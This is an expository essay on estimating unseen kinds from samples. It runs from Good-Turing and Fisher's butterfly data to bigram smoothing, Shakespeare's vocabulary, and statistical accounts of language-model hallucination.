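# Estimating the unseen: from counting species to the knowledge gaps of language models

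## What does it mean to estimate what has not been seen?

The unseen-species problem is how to infer from a sample something about what the sample missed. The name comes from ecology, where a collector who has trapped butterflies for two years may want to know how many new species two more years would bring. Linguists have faced the same problem when studying Shakespeare's vocabulary, as have codebreakers working on enemy ciphers. Since 2023, computer scientists have applied methods developed for this problem to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

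Suppose a birdwatcher writes down the first 20 birds to visit a garden: seven sparrows, four blackbirds, three robins, two greenfinches, and one each of wren, jay, siskin and bullfinch. These eight kinds are probably not all there are, but "how much is missing?" can mean three things. The first is the chance that the next bird will be of a kind not yet on the list. Statisticians call this the *missing mass*, and its complement, the share of future birds whose kind is already on the list, the *coverage* of the sample. The second is the number of new kinds that a further sample would add. Estimating this is called *extrapolation*, and the extrapolation factor t is the size of the further sample divided by the size of the first, so t = 1 for another 20 birds and t = 10 for another 200. The third is the total number of kinds that visit the garden, seen and unseen, which ecologists call *richness*.

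Answering any of these questions requires an account of how the list came about, and the usual one is very simple. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a zoologist on an island with an unknown, possibly infinite, number of species. The zoologist sees one animal at a time, and each species has a fixed probability of being the one that appears. *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization* (Lladser, Gouet and Reeder, 2011) describes the same process as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. The draws are independent, every observation belongs to exactly one kind, and the observer can tell when two observations are of the same kind.

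Real gardens violate all of these assumptions. Siskins come in flocks, so seeing one makes seeing another more likely. Summer visitors leave in September. A birdwatcher who writes "hedge sparrow" one day and "dunnock" the next will count two kinds where there is one. This last error matters more than it seems to, because spurious kinds tend to turn up once each, and the estimates depend heavily on *singletons*, the kinds seen exactly once. The problem is bad enough in genetics that researchers who define species by their DNA sequences often delete the singletons before they start, because a sequence that appears once is likely to be a reading error (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025, *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*).

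### A small probability can hide a large number

Under this model, a kind with probability p is absent from a sample of n observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The three questions concern the same absent kinds and differ only in how much weight each kind gets. The weight is p for the missing mass, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for the expected number of new kinds in the next m observations (the chance of seeing that kind at least once), and 1 for the richness. When m is 1, the second weight equals p, which is why Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, can treat extrapolation as the many-step version of the missing-mass question. As m grows, the second weight approaches 1, the weight for richness. A kind with a probability of one in a million adds almost nothing to the missing mass but adds as much to the richness as a common kind.

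Two invented populations show how much the answers can differ. In the lopsided one, ten common kinds share 99% of the probability equally and 10,000 rare kinds share the remaining 1%. In the even one, there are 100 kinds, each with a probability of 1%. Someone draws 100 observations from each population.

| Expected result after 100 observations | Lopsided population | Even population |
|---|---|---|
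| Kinds seen | about 11 | about 63 |
| Missing mass | about 1% | about 37% |
| New kinds in the next 100 observations | about 1 | about 23 |
| Kinds still unseen | about 9,999 | about 37 |

The even population is much less explored when measured by missing mass, but the lopsided one has more than 250 times as many kinds still to find.

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds found against the number of observations made. The missing mass is the slope of this curve at the point reached so far, a relation that *On species richness and rarefaction* derives for the expected values. Extrapolation estimates how much further the curve will rise over a given number of additional observations, and richness is the curve's ceiling. For the lopsided population, the curve rises quickly to ten kinds and then looks flat, gaining one kind per hundred observations, but it is still far below its ceiling.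 The collector needs about 700,000 observations to find half of the rare kinds.

If the 10,000 rare kinds were replaced with ten million, still sharing 1% between them, a sample of 100 would look exactly the same. The two cases can be told apart only when some rare kind turns up a second time. On average, the first such repeat comes after about 12,500 observations with 10,000 rare kinds and after about 400,000 with ten million. This is the main reason richness is so much harder to estimate than missing mass. In *Estimating the Number of Species*, Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) reviewed more than 120 works on the number of kinds and found the problem "quite resistant to statistical solution", because however many kinds a sample contains, it may still miss a great many very rare ones. Lladser and colleagues, who study microbes in the human gut and on the skin, therefore predicted the missing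 mass instead of trying to count the species.

Schmitz and Rahmann describe coverage as the proportion of *species* that the sample contains, but estimate it with a formula for the chance that the next *individual* belongs to a known species. The two quantities agree when all kinds are equally common. In the even population, the sample holds 63% of the kinds, the next observation has a 63% chance of belonging to one of them, and dividing the number of kinds seen by the coverage gives the right total, 100. In the lopsided population, coverage is 99% but the sample holds only about one in 900 of the kinds, and the same division gives a total of 11. Consistent with this, simple singleton-based estimates in Schmitz and Rahmann's tests tended to be too low for heterogeneous populations when the sample was only 1% to 5% of the whole.

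Milder cases occur in nature. *From 153-year-old records to contemporary discoveries*, a survey of land snails on Penang Hill in Malaysia, reports 50 species from 33 plots and a coverage of 92.3%. The survey counts a species once for each plot where it is present, however abundant it is there. Extrapolating the data to a larger number of plots gives an expected total of 94 species, so despite its high coverage, the survey found just over half of the expected number.

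### The table of counts

For none of these questions does it matter that the commonest bird was a sparrow. Only the pattern of repetition matters, so statisticians throw the names away and keep a table of how many kinds appeared once, how many twice, and so on. Writing fr for the number of kinds seen exactly r times, the garden gives:

| Times seen, r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
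| Number of kinds, fr | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row adds up to the eight kinds seen, and multiplying each fr by its r and adding the results gives the n = 20 observations. Richness is the number of kinds seen plus f0, the number of kinds seen zero times. We have to estimate f0 because we can't count it from any sample.

The natural way to turn such counts into probabilities is to use the observed frequency, so seven sparrows in 20 birds gives sparrows a probability of 35%. This works well for common kinds, but it overestimates the rare kinds that were seen and underestimates those that were not. Suppose the garden has 100 occasional visitors, each with a true probability of 0.2%, so that together they make up 20% of all visits. In 20 observations about four of them will appear, almost certainly once each. Each of those four is then given a probability of 5%, which is 25 times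 too high. The other 96 are given zero, because the frequencies of the kinds already seen add up to 100%.

Assigning zero probability to an event because it has not been seen is a serious error. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of word pairs in English. Any collection of text lacks most of the possible pairs, and a program that relied on observed frequency would treat every missing pair, and every sentence containing one, as impossible. The usual penalty for a probability estimate is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, so the penalty is infinite if an event rated at zero occurs even once.

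An old remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one to every count, including the zeros, so its result depends on how many zeros there are. If the birdwatcher assumes that the garden has 12 kinds, the rule gives the four unseen ones a combined probability of 12.5%. Assuming 100 kinds raises the combined probability of the 92 unseen ones to 77%. The rule therefore requires a figure for richness to estimate missing mass, which is backwards because richness is harder to know.

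The garden with 100 occasional visitors hints at a better method. The four kinds seen only once make up 20% of the observations, close to the 19.2% true share of the 96 unseen kinds. This near-match is not a coincidence. The Good-Turing estimate uses this relationship to put the missing mass at f1/n, the fraction of observations that belong to kinds seen only once.

### Two samples in one language model

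*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training on a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the model assigns high probability to text that resembles its training text. The model at this stage is called a *base model*. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it a useful assistant. To produce text, a computer draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and draws again. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so this process is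 equivalent to drawing a document from the model's distribution.

Training penalizes zero probabilities as heavily as the word-pair example suggests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that only recited documents from an error-free training set would never say anything false, but it would fail to match the distribution of language because it would give no probability to documents outside that set. A base model therefore has to give some probability to statements absent from its training text, and some of those statements are false. A plausible falsehood of this kind is a *hallucination*. The risk is greatest for *arbitrary facts*, such as a stranger's birthday, which follow no pattern. A model can't work them out from a rule, as it can when it adds numbers it hasn't seen before.

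*Innovation* (2026) treats the training data as n independent draws from a true distribution of documents, which a learning algorithm turns into the model's own distribution. The training text is therefore a sample of the world's text, and the kinds being counted are facts. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while someone else's may appear once, in an obituary. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the world's text is absent from the training text.

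Even the whole web can leave out many facts, because facts have a *long tail*, meaning that a great many of them are individually rare but together make up much of the whole. Kalai and Vempala note that in such data, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, even as the collection grows.

The second sample comes from the model itself. Anyone can give it the same request thousands of times and tabulate the answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematical theorems in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They repeatedly asked models for names of theorems, discarded those they could not verify, merged duplicates such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem", and counted how many theorems came up once, twice and so on. Here the kinds are things the model can say, and the unseen kinds are those it has not yet said.

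The sample of training text and the sample of model outputs are easy to confuse, because f1 and n are used for both. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. In the sample of outputs these are three singletons out of three observations, which suggests that the model would give many other dates if asked again. They don't directly measure how often the true date occurs in the training text, which might be never, once or several times. Asking the model a thousand more times would leave fewer of its possible answers unseen, but it would not fill the gaps in its training text.

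The distributions behind the two samples can be compared, though, and *calibration* is a way of comparing them. For a calibrated weather forecaster, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's statements, requiring that a fraction q of those the model rates near probability q be true. Kalai and Vempala use a different version, in which the pieces of information that a model generates with probability z should appear, on average, in about a fraction z of natural text. Calibration is a modest requirement in either form, since even a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning meets it.

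The two samples also suit different questions. The missing mass of the training text is the relevant quantity for estimating how often a model errs, because an error rate is a share of the model's statements. Estimating how many theorems a model can name is a question of richness, or at least of long extrapolation, and rare kinds make it difficult. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses samples drawn from models to estimate separately the chance that the next draw is new and the total number of kinds. It also says that once the chance of a new draw decays toward zero, sampling "has closed its space". This is a safe claim about probability, but it is false as a claim about the number of kinds, because in the lopsided population nearly 10,000 kinds remain unseen when that chance is 1%.

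The two samples also differ in how well they fit the model of independent draws. Web text fits it less well because people copy one another's text and the web changes from year to year. If a language model's internal numbers stay fixed and it is asked the same thing in a fresh conversation each time, its replies are independent draws from one distribution. But independence can fail when the items within each reply are counted separately. Li and colleagues requested 20 theorems per reply, and the 20 names in one list are not independent of each other, because a list seldom names the same theorem twice.

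## How can things seen once reveal the chance of something new?

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the rule that estimates the missing mass as f1/n at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, where the work depended heavily on inferences about probabilities. Good published it in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. In the abstract, reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, Good describes the problem as one about animals and credits Turing with "the most interesting formula".

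The rule uses kinds that the observer has seen to measure those that the observer has not, and taking one observation out of the sample shows how the two are connected. Suppose we pick one of the 20 garden birds at random and set it aside. The other 19 are now the sample, and the bird set aside is a fresh observation to test against them. It is of a new kind only if no other bird of its kind is among the 19, so it must be the wren, the jay, the siskin or the bullfinch, the kinds seen only once. Four of the 20 possible choices produce a new kind, so the estimate is 20%.

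Strictly, this argument estimates the missing mass of a sample of 19, and the birdwatcher has 20, but a short calculation shows that the difference matters little.

### Two averages that almost coincide

The chance (1 − p)ⁿ that a sample misses a kind, weighted by p and summed over all kinds, gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a kind to be a singleton, one of the n observations must show it and the other n − 1 must miss it. Any of the n observations could be the one, so the probability is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds gives the expected f1, and dividing by n gives

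expected f1/n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations, as the bird set aside suggested. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves Σ p × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Because np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ can't exceed 1/n. The difference is an average of these values weighted by p, so f1/n is too high on average, but by no more than 1/n. In the population of 100 equally common kinds, the expected missing mass after 100 observations is 36.60% and the expected f1/n is 36.97%, a gap of 0.37 percentage points, within the limit of one point.

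Unlike Laplace's rule, the estimate doesn't require knowing the number of kinds or assuming anything about how common they are. It does require independent draws from fixed probabilities, and web text doesn't meet that condition.

### How far one sample can stray

Someone with a single sample needs more than agreement on average, because both f1/n and the missing mass vary from sample to sample. The missing mass varies because it depends on which kinds the observer happened to catch. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved that each quantity stays close to its average whatever the distribution. For f1/n, this is because changing one observation changes f1 by at most two (replacing the wren with a second jay removes two singletons), so no single observation has much influence on f1/n.

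Kalai and Vempala add the two margins to the 1/n gap between the averages. With probability at least 1 − g,

|missing mass − f1/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/g)/n),

where g is the risk of failure that one is willing to accept. Take n = 10,000 and g = 0.05. Then ln 80 is about 4.38, the square root is 0.0209, and the whole margin comes to 0.051. If 3,000 of the 10,000 observations are singletons, the missing mass lies between about 25% and 35%, with at least 95% confidence. Cutting the risk to 1% widens the margin only to 5.9 points, but making the margin ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many observations. For the 20 garden birds the margin is more than 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless there.

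These margins have to cover the least favourable distribution, and ordinary errors are much smaller. When the kinds are numerous and rare, the typical error is roughly √(f1 + 2f2)/n. With 3,000 singletons and, say, 800 kinds seen twice, that is about 0.7 of a percentage point. But an error of that size can still be large relative to the missing mass. In the lopsided population, the missing mass after 100 observations is about 1%, and more than a third of such samples contain no singletons, so the estimate is zero.

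Real speech is a harder test of the estimate than an urn. In the University of Pennsylvania's example, the first 100,000 words of a collection of transcribed conversations contained 5,978 distinct words, of which 2,748 occurred once. Dividing 2,748 by 100,000 gives an estimate that about 2.7% of further words will be new. The next 100,000 words added 2,510 distinct words, 9% fewer than 2,748. This comparison is a little unfair to the estimate, because the estimate covers every occurrence of a new word, while the 2,510 includes each new word only once. Over the full 23.7 million words, new words appeared more often than predicted, by an average of about 14 per 100,000 words, as would be expected if speakers keep moving on to new topics.

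### Correcting the other counts

Observed frequencies add up to one, so the missing mass, the total probability of unseen kinds, has to be subtracted from the frequencies of the kinds already seen. Good and Turing's method also gives the amount to subtract from each.

Set one observation aside again. Its kind appears r times among the remaining observations exactly when it appeared r + 1 times in the full sample. There are f(r+1) kinds with that count and each accounts for r + 1 observations, so the chance that the next observation belongs to some kind seen r times is about (r + 1)f(r+1)/n. Sharing this equally among the fr kinds seen r times gives each of them a probability of r\*/n, where

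r\* = (r + 1) f(r+1) / fr.

The corrected count r\* replaces the raw count r. When r = 0, the formula gives the unseen kinds a total probability of f1/n, so the estimate of the missing mass is a special case of it.

In *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, an abbreviated account of a study published in full in 1991, Church and Gale tested the formula on *bigrams*, or pairs of adjacent words. They used 44 million words of Associated Press news from 1988, with nearly identical articles removed. They put the pairs that began with an even-numbered word into one half and the rest into the other. They computed r\* from the first half, then found the average number of times that pairs with each raw count in that half occurred in the second.

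| Count in first half, r | Number of pairs, fr | Corrected count, r\* | Average count in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.5 billion | 0.0000128 | 0.0000127 |
| 1 | 2,053,146 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 458,136 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 191,809 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 107,522 | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 69,883 | 4.19 | 4.22 |
| 6 | 48,809 | 5.21 | 5.20 |
| 7 | 36,345 | 6.21 | 6.20 |
| 8 | 28,201 | 7.28 | 7.22 |

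For pairs seen once, for example, r\* is 2 × 458,136 / 2,053,146 = 0.446. Pairs that occurred once in the first half occurred less than half a time, on average, in the second, so the raw count is too high by a factor of more than two. The estimate of the missing mass was just as accurate. Pairs absent from the first half accounted for 2,046,125 occurrences in the second, and the prediction from f1 was 2,053,146, which is 0.3% too high.

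Church and Gale chose the odd-even split to make the two halves as alike as possible. When they divided the text into two half-years instead, they got "two quite different samples". So the table is good evidence for the formula when its assumptions nearly hold, but it is not evidence that the formula can use news from one half of the year to predict news from the other.

The formula needs large counts as well. On the garden list it gives absurd results. It lowers the wren and the other singletons from 1 to 0.5, which is reasonable, but raises the greenfinches from 2 to 3 and the robins from 3 to 4. It reduces the blackbirds and sparrows to zero because no kind appeared five or eight times. It also assigns 35% of the probability to kinds seen six times, although there are none. Larger samples can have the same problem. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995)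 describes 30,902 sound patterns from recorded English speech. No pattern occurred exactly 11 times, so any pattern that occurred ten times gets a corrected count of zero.

The theorem behind r\* uses expected numbers of kinds, whereas fr is the number observed in one sample. The two are close for singletons because there are so many of them, but at higher counts fr jumps between zero and one. Statisticians therefore *smooth* the table before using it, replacing the observed numbers with a regular series that could plausibly be their expected values. Good suggested several ways of doing this, including drawing curves freehand and having different people smooth them again.

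Gale and Sampson's own recipe, Simple Good-Turing, is easier to repeat. It first spreads each fr over the gaps around it. For example, the single garden kind seen four times counts as half a kind, because the nearest counts that occur are three and seven. It then fits a straight line to the results on a graph with logarithmic scales, where data on language usually lie close to a line. Starting from r = 1, the recipe uses the raw fr as long as they give a corrected count significantly different from the line's, then uses the line for all larger r. Finally, it rescales the probabilities of the seen kinds to add up to 1 − f1/n.

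Gale and Sampson tested the recipe on 20 artificial texts of 100,000 words, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 100,000 words. For words that occurred at most ten times, including those that never occurred, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.15. Adding one half to every count was typically off by a factor of about three, even though Gale and Sampson gave that method the true vocabulary size, which a real user would seldom know. However, the words in these texts were drawn independently, and Gale and Sampson left open how much less accurate the recipe would be on real language.

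### Predicting the next word from the last few

Before neural networks took over, the standard language model was the *n-gram model*, which predicts each word from the one or two words before it. (Here n is the length of the word sequence, not the sample size.) Such models constantly encounter unseen word sequences. The news text had a vocabulary of 400,653 words, which makes about 160 billion possible pairs, and nearly all of them were missing from one half of the text, which had 22 million words. In *Poor Estimates of Context are Worse than None*, Gale and Church found that neighbouring words helped a spelling corrector when Good-Turing estimates supplied the probabilities, but were useless with raw frequencies or with a constant added to each count.

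Good-Turing gives one total probability for all the unseen pairs. Dividing it equally among 160 billion of them would ignore the fact that two common words are more likely to occur together than two rare ones. Church and Gale therefore grouped the pairs by the product of their word frequencies and applied the correction within each group. This let them distinguish about 1,200 significantly different probabilities among pairs with a count of zero, spread over five orders of magnitude. The product can still mislead. Gale and Sampson point out that it rates "the if" far too highly because both words are common, even though grammar rarely allows that sequence.

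Slava Katz had built the same idea into a complete model in 1987. Suppose that a text contains "strong tea" but neither "strong coffee" nor "strong gaslight". Katz's method lowers the count of every rare pair that begins with "strong", roughly from r to r\*. This frees some probability, which the method divides among all the words that never followed "strong", in proportion to how common each is in the whole text, so "coffee" gets more than "gaslight". This is called *back-off* because the model falls back on the frequencies of single words when a pair never appears. Katz left counts above five unchanged because he considered them reliable. The rarer pairs then have to supply the whole missing mass, so on Church and Gale's numbers the count for a pair seen once would fall to about 0.35 instead of 0.446.

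Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, explain two observations that led from there to a better method. The first is that the size of the correction is similar for most counts. In the news table, the difference between r and r\* is 0.55 for pairs seen once and between 0.72 and 0.81 for pairs seen two to eight times. Subtracting a single constant from every count is therefore almost as accurate as the full formula, and much simpler. A standard choice for the constant is f1/(f1 + 2f2), which is 0.69 for the news pairs.

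"Francisco" is a common word in American news, but it follows hardly any word except "San". A model that falls back on overall word frequency therefore gives it too high a probability after other words. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney introduced in 1995, subtracts a constant from the count of each observed word pair and changes the fallback. Each word's share now depends on how many different words it has followed, so "Francisco" gets very little. The model uses the fallback mainly for pairs it has seen rarely or never, and a word that has already followed many different words is more likely to follow another new one.

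Chen and Goodman compared the main methods on several collections of text, using training sets of many sizes, and scored each by its average logarithmic penalty per word on text not used in training. Katz's method did well on sequences with large counts, and Kneser-Ney did well on those with small counts. A modified Kneser-Ney, which subtracts different constants for counts of one, two, and three or more, performed better than every other method they tested. Good-Turing therefore fell out of use in language models, though its estimate of the missing mass still holds. Its weakness was in dividing that mass among particular word sequences, because the table of counts contains no information about them.

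### Why it works so well, and what works better

For decades people used Good-Turing because it worked, without a satisfying explanation of why. Theorists usually rank methods by their worst expected loss over all possible distributions. By that standard, adding a constant to every count is about as good as possible, but it does badly on real text, so the standard didn't help explain why Good-Turing worked.

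In 2015, Alon Orlitsky and Ananda Suresh proposed a different comparison in *Competitive Distribution Estimation: Why is Good-Turing Good?* They measured a method against a rival statistician who sees the same sample and also has the list of true probabilities, without the names. In the garden, this rival would know that one kind accounts for 30% of visits and another for 22%, but not which kinds they are. A method's loss is the expected extra logarithmic penalty from using estimated probabilities in place of the true ones. Its *regret* is how much more it loses than the rival does, for whichever distribution makes the gap largest.

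Orlitsky and Suresh proved that the regret of a Good-Turing variant shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, however many kinds there are. With enough data, knowing the exact probabilities but not which kind each belongs to gives almost no advantage over having only the table of counts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the variant's regret falls at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3), where n is the sample size, and a more complicated variant achieves 1/n^(1/2). They also proved that no method can do better than 1/n^(2/3) when there are many possible kinds.

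Han and colleagues improved on this in 2025 with an idea that Good had considered in 1953. Good wrote that the most satisfactory way to smooth the counts would be to consider every possible population and choose the one that made the data most probable. But this, he wrote in a passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania notes, "leads to a mathematical problem that I have not solved". The method is now called *nonparametric maximum likelihood*, and computers can carry it out efficiently. It treats the expected counts of the kinds as draws from an unknown distribution, and finds the distribution that best explains the whole table. From this it calculates how many kinds should appear once, twice and so on, and uses those numbers in the old formula for r\* in place of the raw fr. This removes the absurdities in the garden example, because a kind with a higher count always gets at least as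 high a probability, and a kind on the list never gets zero.

Han and colleagues prove that the regret of this method, with a small safeguard for unseen kinds, falls at the best possible rate, 1/n^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the usual form of Good-Turing, which switches to raw frequencies above some threshold, can't do better than roughly 1/n^(1/2), whatever the threshold. Making the sample a thousand times larger divides the regret by 100 at the first rate and by about 32 at the second. But the logarithmic factor in the theorem is the 14th power of ln(nk), where k is the number of possible kinds. For 10,000 observations and 10,000 kinds, that factor is about 5 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem gives no useful figure for a sample of ordinary size, and the case for using the method in practice has to come from tests.

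The new method did better than Good-Turing in most tests. With 10,000 artificial kinds and samples of 1,000 to 50,000, it had lower regret on nearly every type of distribution. The exception was Zipf's law, under which the probability of a kind falls as a power of its rank, roughly as word frequencies do. There Good-Turing was better on small samples but worse on larger ones. Han and colleagues also estimated the word frequencies of all of *Hamlet* and of the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings* from parts of each. The new method did better over a wide range of sample sizes, whether the words came from random places or from a continuous stretch at the beginning. It also did better on census data covering 294 million Americans and 162,254 surnames, where they applied it only to the rarer names.

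The Good-Turing variant that performed worse in these comparisons adds one to f(r+1) and switches to raw frequencies at higher counts. The comparisons did not include Gale and Sampson's method, which uses a fitted line. They also covered estimates of the full list of probabilities, not just the missing mass. Unlike f1/n, the new method requires the number of possible kinds.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues fitted the distribution to *Hamlet* alone and used it to correct the counts in a 20% sample of each of Shakespeare's other plays. This correction outperformed Good-Turing on 32 of 38 plays, and on 18 it also outperformed the same method fitted to the play in question. The way a writer's vocabulary divides into common and rare words in one play evidently carries over to the writer's other plays, but the fit to *Hamlet* did not carry over to Tolkien.

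## How many new kinds would a larger sample bring?

The chance that the next observation is new is a poor guide to how many new kinds a long further search would find. Alexander Steven Corbet, a naturalist at the British Museum, wanted to know the latter in the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, quote the statistician Bradley Efron's account, in which Corbet took his table of counts to R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, and asked how many new species he would see if he went back for another two years. This is extrapolation with t = 1, because the second search would be as long as the first.

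Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, give the counts:

| Times caught, r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species, fr | 118 | 74 | 44 | 24 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| **Times caught, r** | **13** | **14** | **15** | **16** | **17** | **18** | **19** | **20** | **21** | **22** | **23** | **24** |
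| Number of species, fr | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The table ends at 24 because Corbet stopped collecting every specimen he saw of a species once he had that many. Another 119 species had more than 24 specimens each, which makes 620 species in all.

Corbet had noticed that the number of species caught r times was close to C/r for some constant C. This can't be exactly right. If C/r species appear r times each, every column of the table accounts for C butterflies, and an endless table would contain infinitely many. Fisher's *logarithmic series* makes the numbers fall slightly faster:

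fr = αxʳ/r,

where x is a little less than 1. Fisher derived it by supposing that the catch of each species varies by chance around its own average, and that these averages differ enormously from one species to the next. The constant α measures how rich in species the group is, whatever the size of the sample. For the butterflies, α is about 135.5 and x is 0.997. The series then gives 135, 67, 45, 33 and 27 species caught one to five times, where Corbet had 118, 74, 44, 24 and 29. Over the whole table, the differences are no larger than chance would produce.

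Summing the series gives the expected number of species in a sample of n individuals, α ln(1 + n/α). A further sample t times as large therefore adds α ln(1 + xt) species, or about 94 for Corbet's next two years.

We can check the formula against the moths that Williams caught in a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In an average year the trap caught 3,902 moths of 176 species. The formula predicts from those two numbers that four years would bring 228 species, and the actual total was 240. An average eighth of the 1933 catch contained 440 moths of about 90 species, which gives a prediction of 210 species for the full four years. Both predictions miss about a fifth of the new species, although t is 3 in the first case and about 35 in the second. The second prediction is impressive for such a small sample, but its accuracy depends on the moths continuing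 to follow Fisher's curve.

### An alternating sum

The answer in Efron's account is 75, and it requires no assumption about how common the different species are:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75.

The sum covers the first 15 counts. It adds the 255 species that Corbet caught an odd number of times and subtracts the 180 that he caught an even number of times, which gives 75. Extending the sum to all 24 counts happens to give 75 as well.

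The signs alternate because each term corrects an error left by the terms before it. The Good-Turing estimate is that a second catch of the same size should contain about 118 butterflies of new species, but this counts a new species once for every specimen. The expected number of pairs of specimens from the same new species is about f2, or 74, and subtracting it corrects the count for any new species that turns up twice. If a species turns up three times, its specimens form three pairs, so the subtraction removes it altogether, and adding the expected number of triples, about f3, puts it back. Later terms make the same kind of correction for species that turn up more often.

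I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published the general formula in 1956. Suppose that each kind turns up at its own steady average rate, and let λ be the number of times a particular kind should appear in the first sample. The chance that it appears exactly r times is e^(−λ) λʳ/r!, which is the *Poisson distribution*. A new kind has to be absent from the first sample, which has probability e^(−λ), and then appear in a further sample t times as large, which has probability 1 − e^(−λt). Summing over all kinds gives

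expected number of new kinds = Σ e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−λt)).

The bracket expands into λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − …, and multiplying each term by e^(−λ) produces tʳ times the chance of exactly r appearances in the first sample. Summed over all kinds, those chances give the expected value of fr. Good and Toulmin replaced the expected values with the observed ones, which gives the estimate

f1t − f2t² + f3t³ − f4t⁴ + …

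For one more observation, t is 1/n. The first term of the series is then f1/n and the others are negligible, so the Good-Turing estimate is a special case.

When t = 1, each species on the list adds or subtracts one, and a cautious standard error is the square root of the number of species in the sum. For the 501 butterfly species this is about 22, so the estimate of 75 doesn't conflict with the 94 from Fisher's curve. Most of the gap comes from the number of singletons, which is 135 on the curve and 118 in Corbet's data.

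### The words Shakespeare did not use

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied the series to Shakespeare, whose known works contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them distinct if "girl" and "girls" count as two. He used 14,376 of the distinct words once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. If someone discovered an equally large body of unknown work, the series predicts that it would contain 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. A version of Fisher's model with an extra parameter predicts 11,483. Both figures assume that the new works resemble the old ones, so Efron and Thisted wouldn't expect their results to hold if the discovery consisted entirely of business letters.

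A much smaller discovery came in 1985, when Gary Taylor, an editor of the Oxford edition of Shakespeare, found a 429-word poem in Oxford with an attribution to Shakespeare. Scholars disagreed about it, and one of them told Time that it was "second-rate, hack work". In 1987 Thisted and Efron compared its vocabulary with what their method predicted. Here t is 429/884,647, or about 0.0005, so only the first term of the series matters, and 14,376 × t gives 6.97 new words. The reasoning behind the corrected count r\* supplies predictions for the other words too. Words that Shakespeare used r times elsewhere should account for about (r + 1)f(r+1)t of the words in the poem. *Statistics [02]: Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021) reproduces the comparison:

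| Uses in the known works | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted distinct words in the poem | 7.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Actual distinct words in the poem | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The poem has nine new words and the prediction was about seven, a difference well within chance. The fit is worse for uncommon words overall. The poem has 118 distinct words that Shakespeare used fewer than 100 times elsewhere, and the prediction was 95, a gap of more than two standard errors. Thisted and Efron gave more weight to a third test, of whether the ratio of actual to predicted words rises or falls with rarity. The poem passed, and they concluded that it fitted Shakespeare's usage about as well as four poems already attributed to him.

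The count of new words was a poor way to identify an author. Thisted and Efron adjusted the prediction for each poem to its total of uncommon words. After this adjustment, a poem by Christopher Marlowe had 10 new words against an expected 10.1, and one by Ben Jonson had 8 against 7.1. Two of Shakespeare's own poems matched their predictions much less closely, with 14 against 7.9 and 1 against 4.0. The third test separated the poets only slightly better. In that test, a trend of zero would be a perfect match. The trend was −0.138 for a poem by John Donne and −0.127 for one of Shakespeare's.

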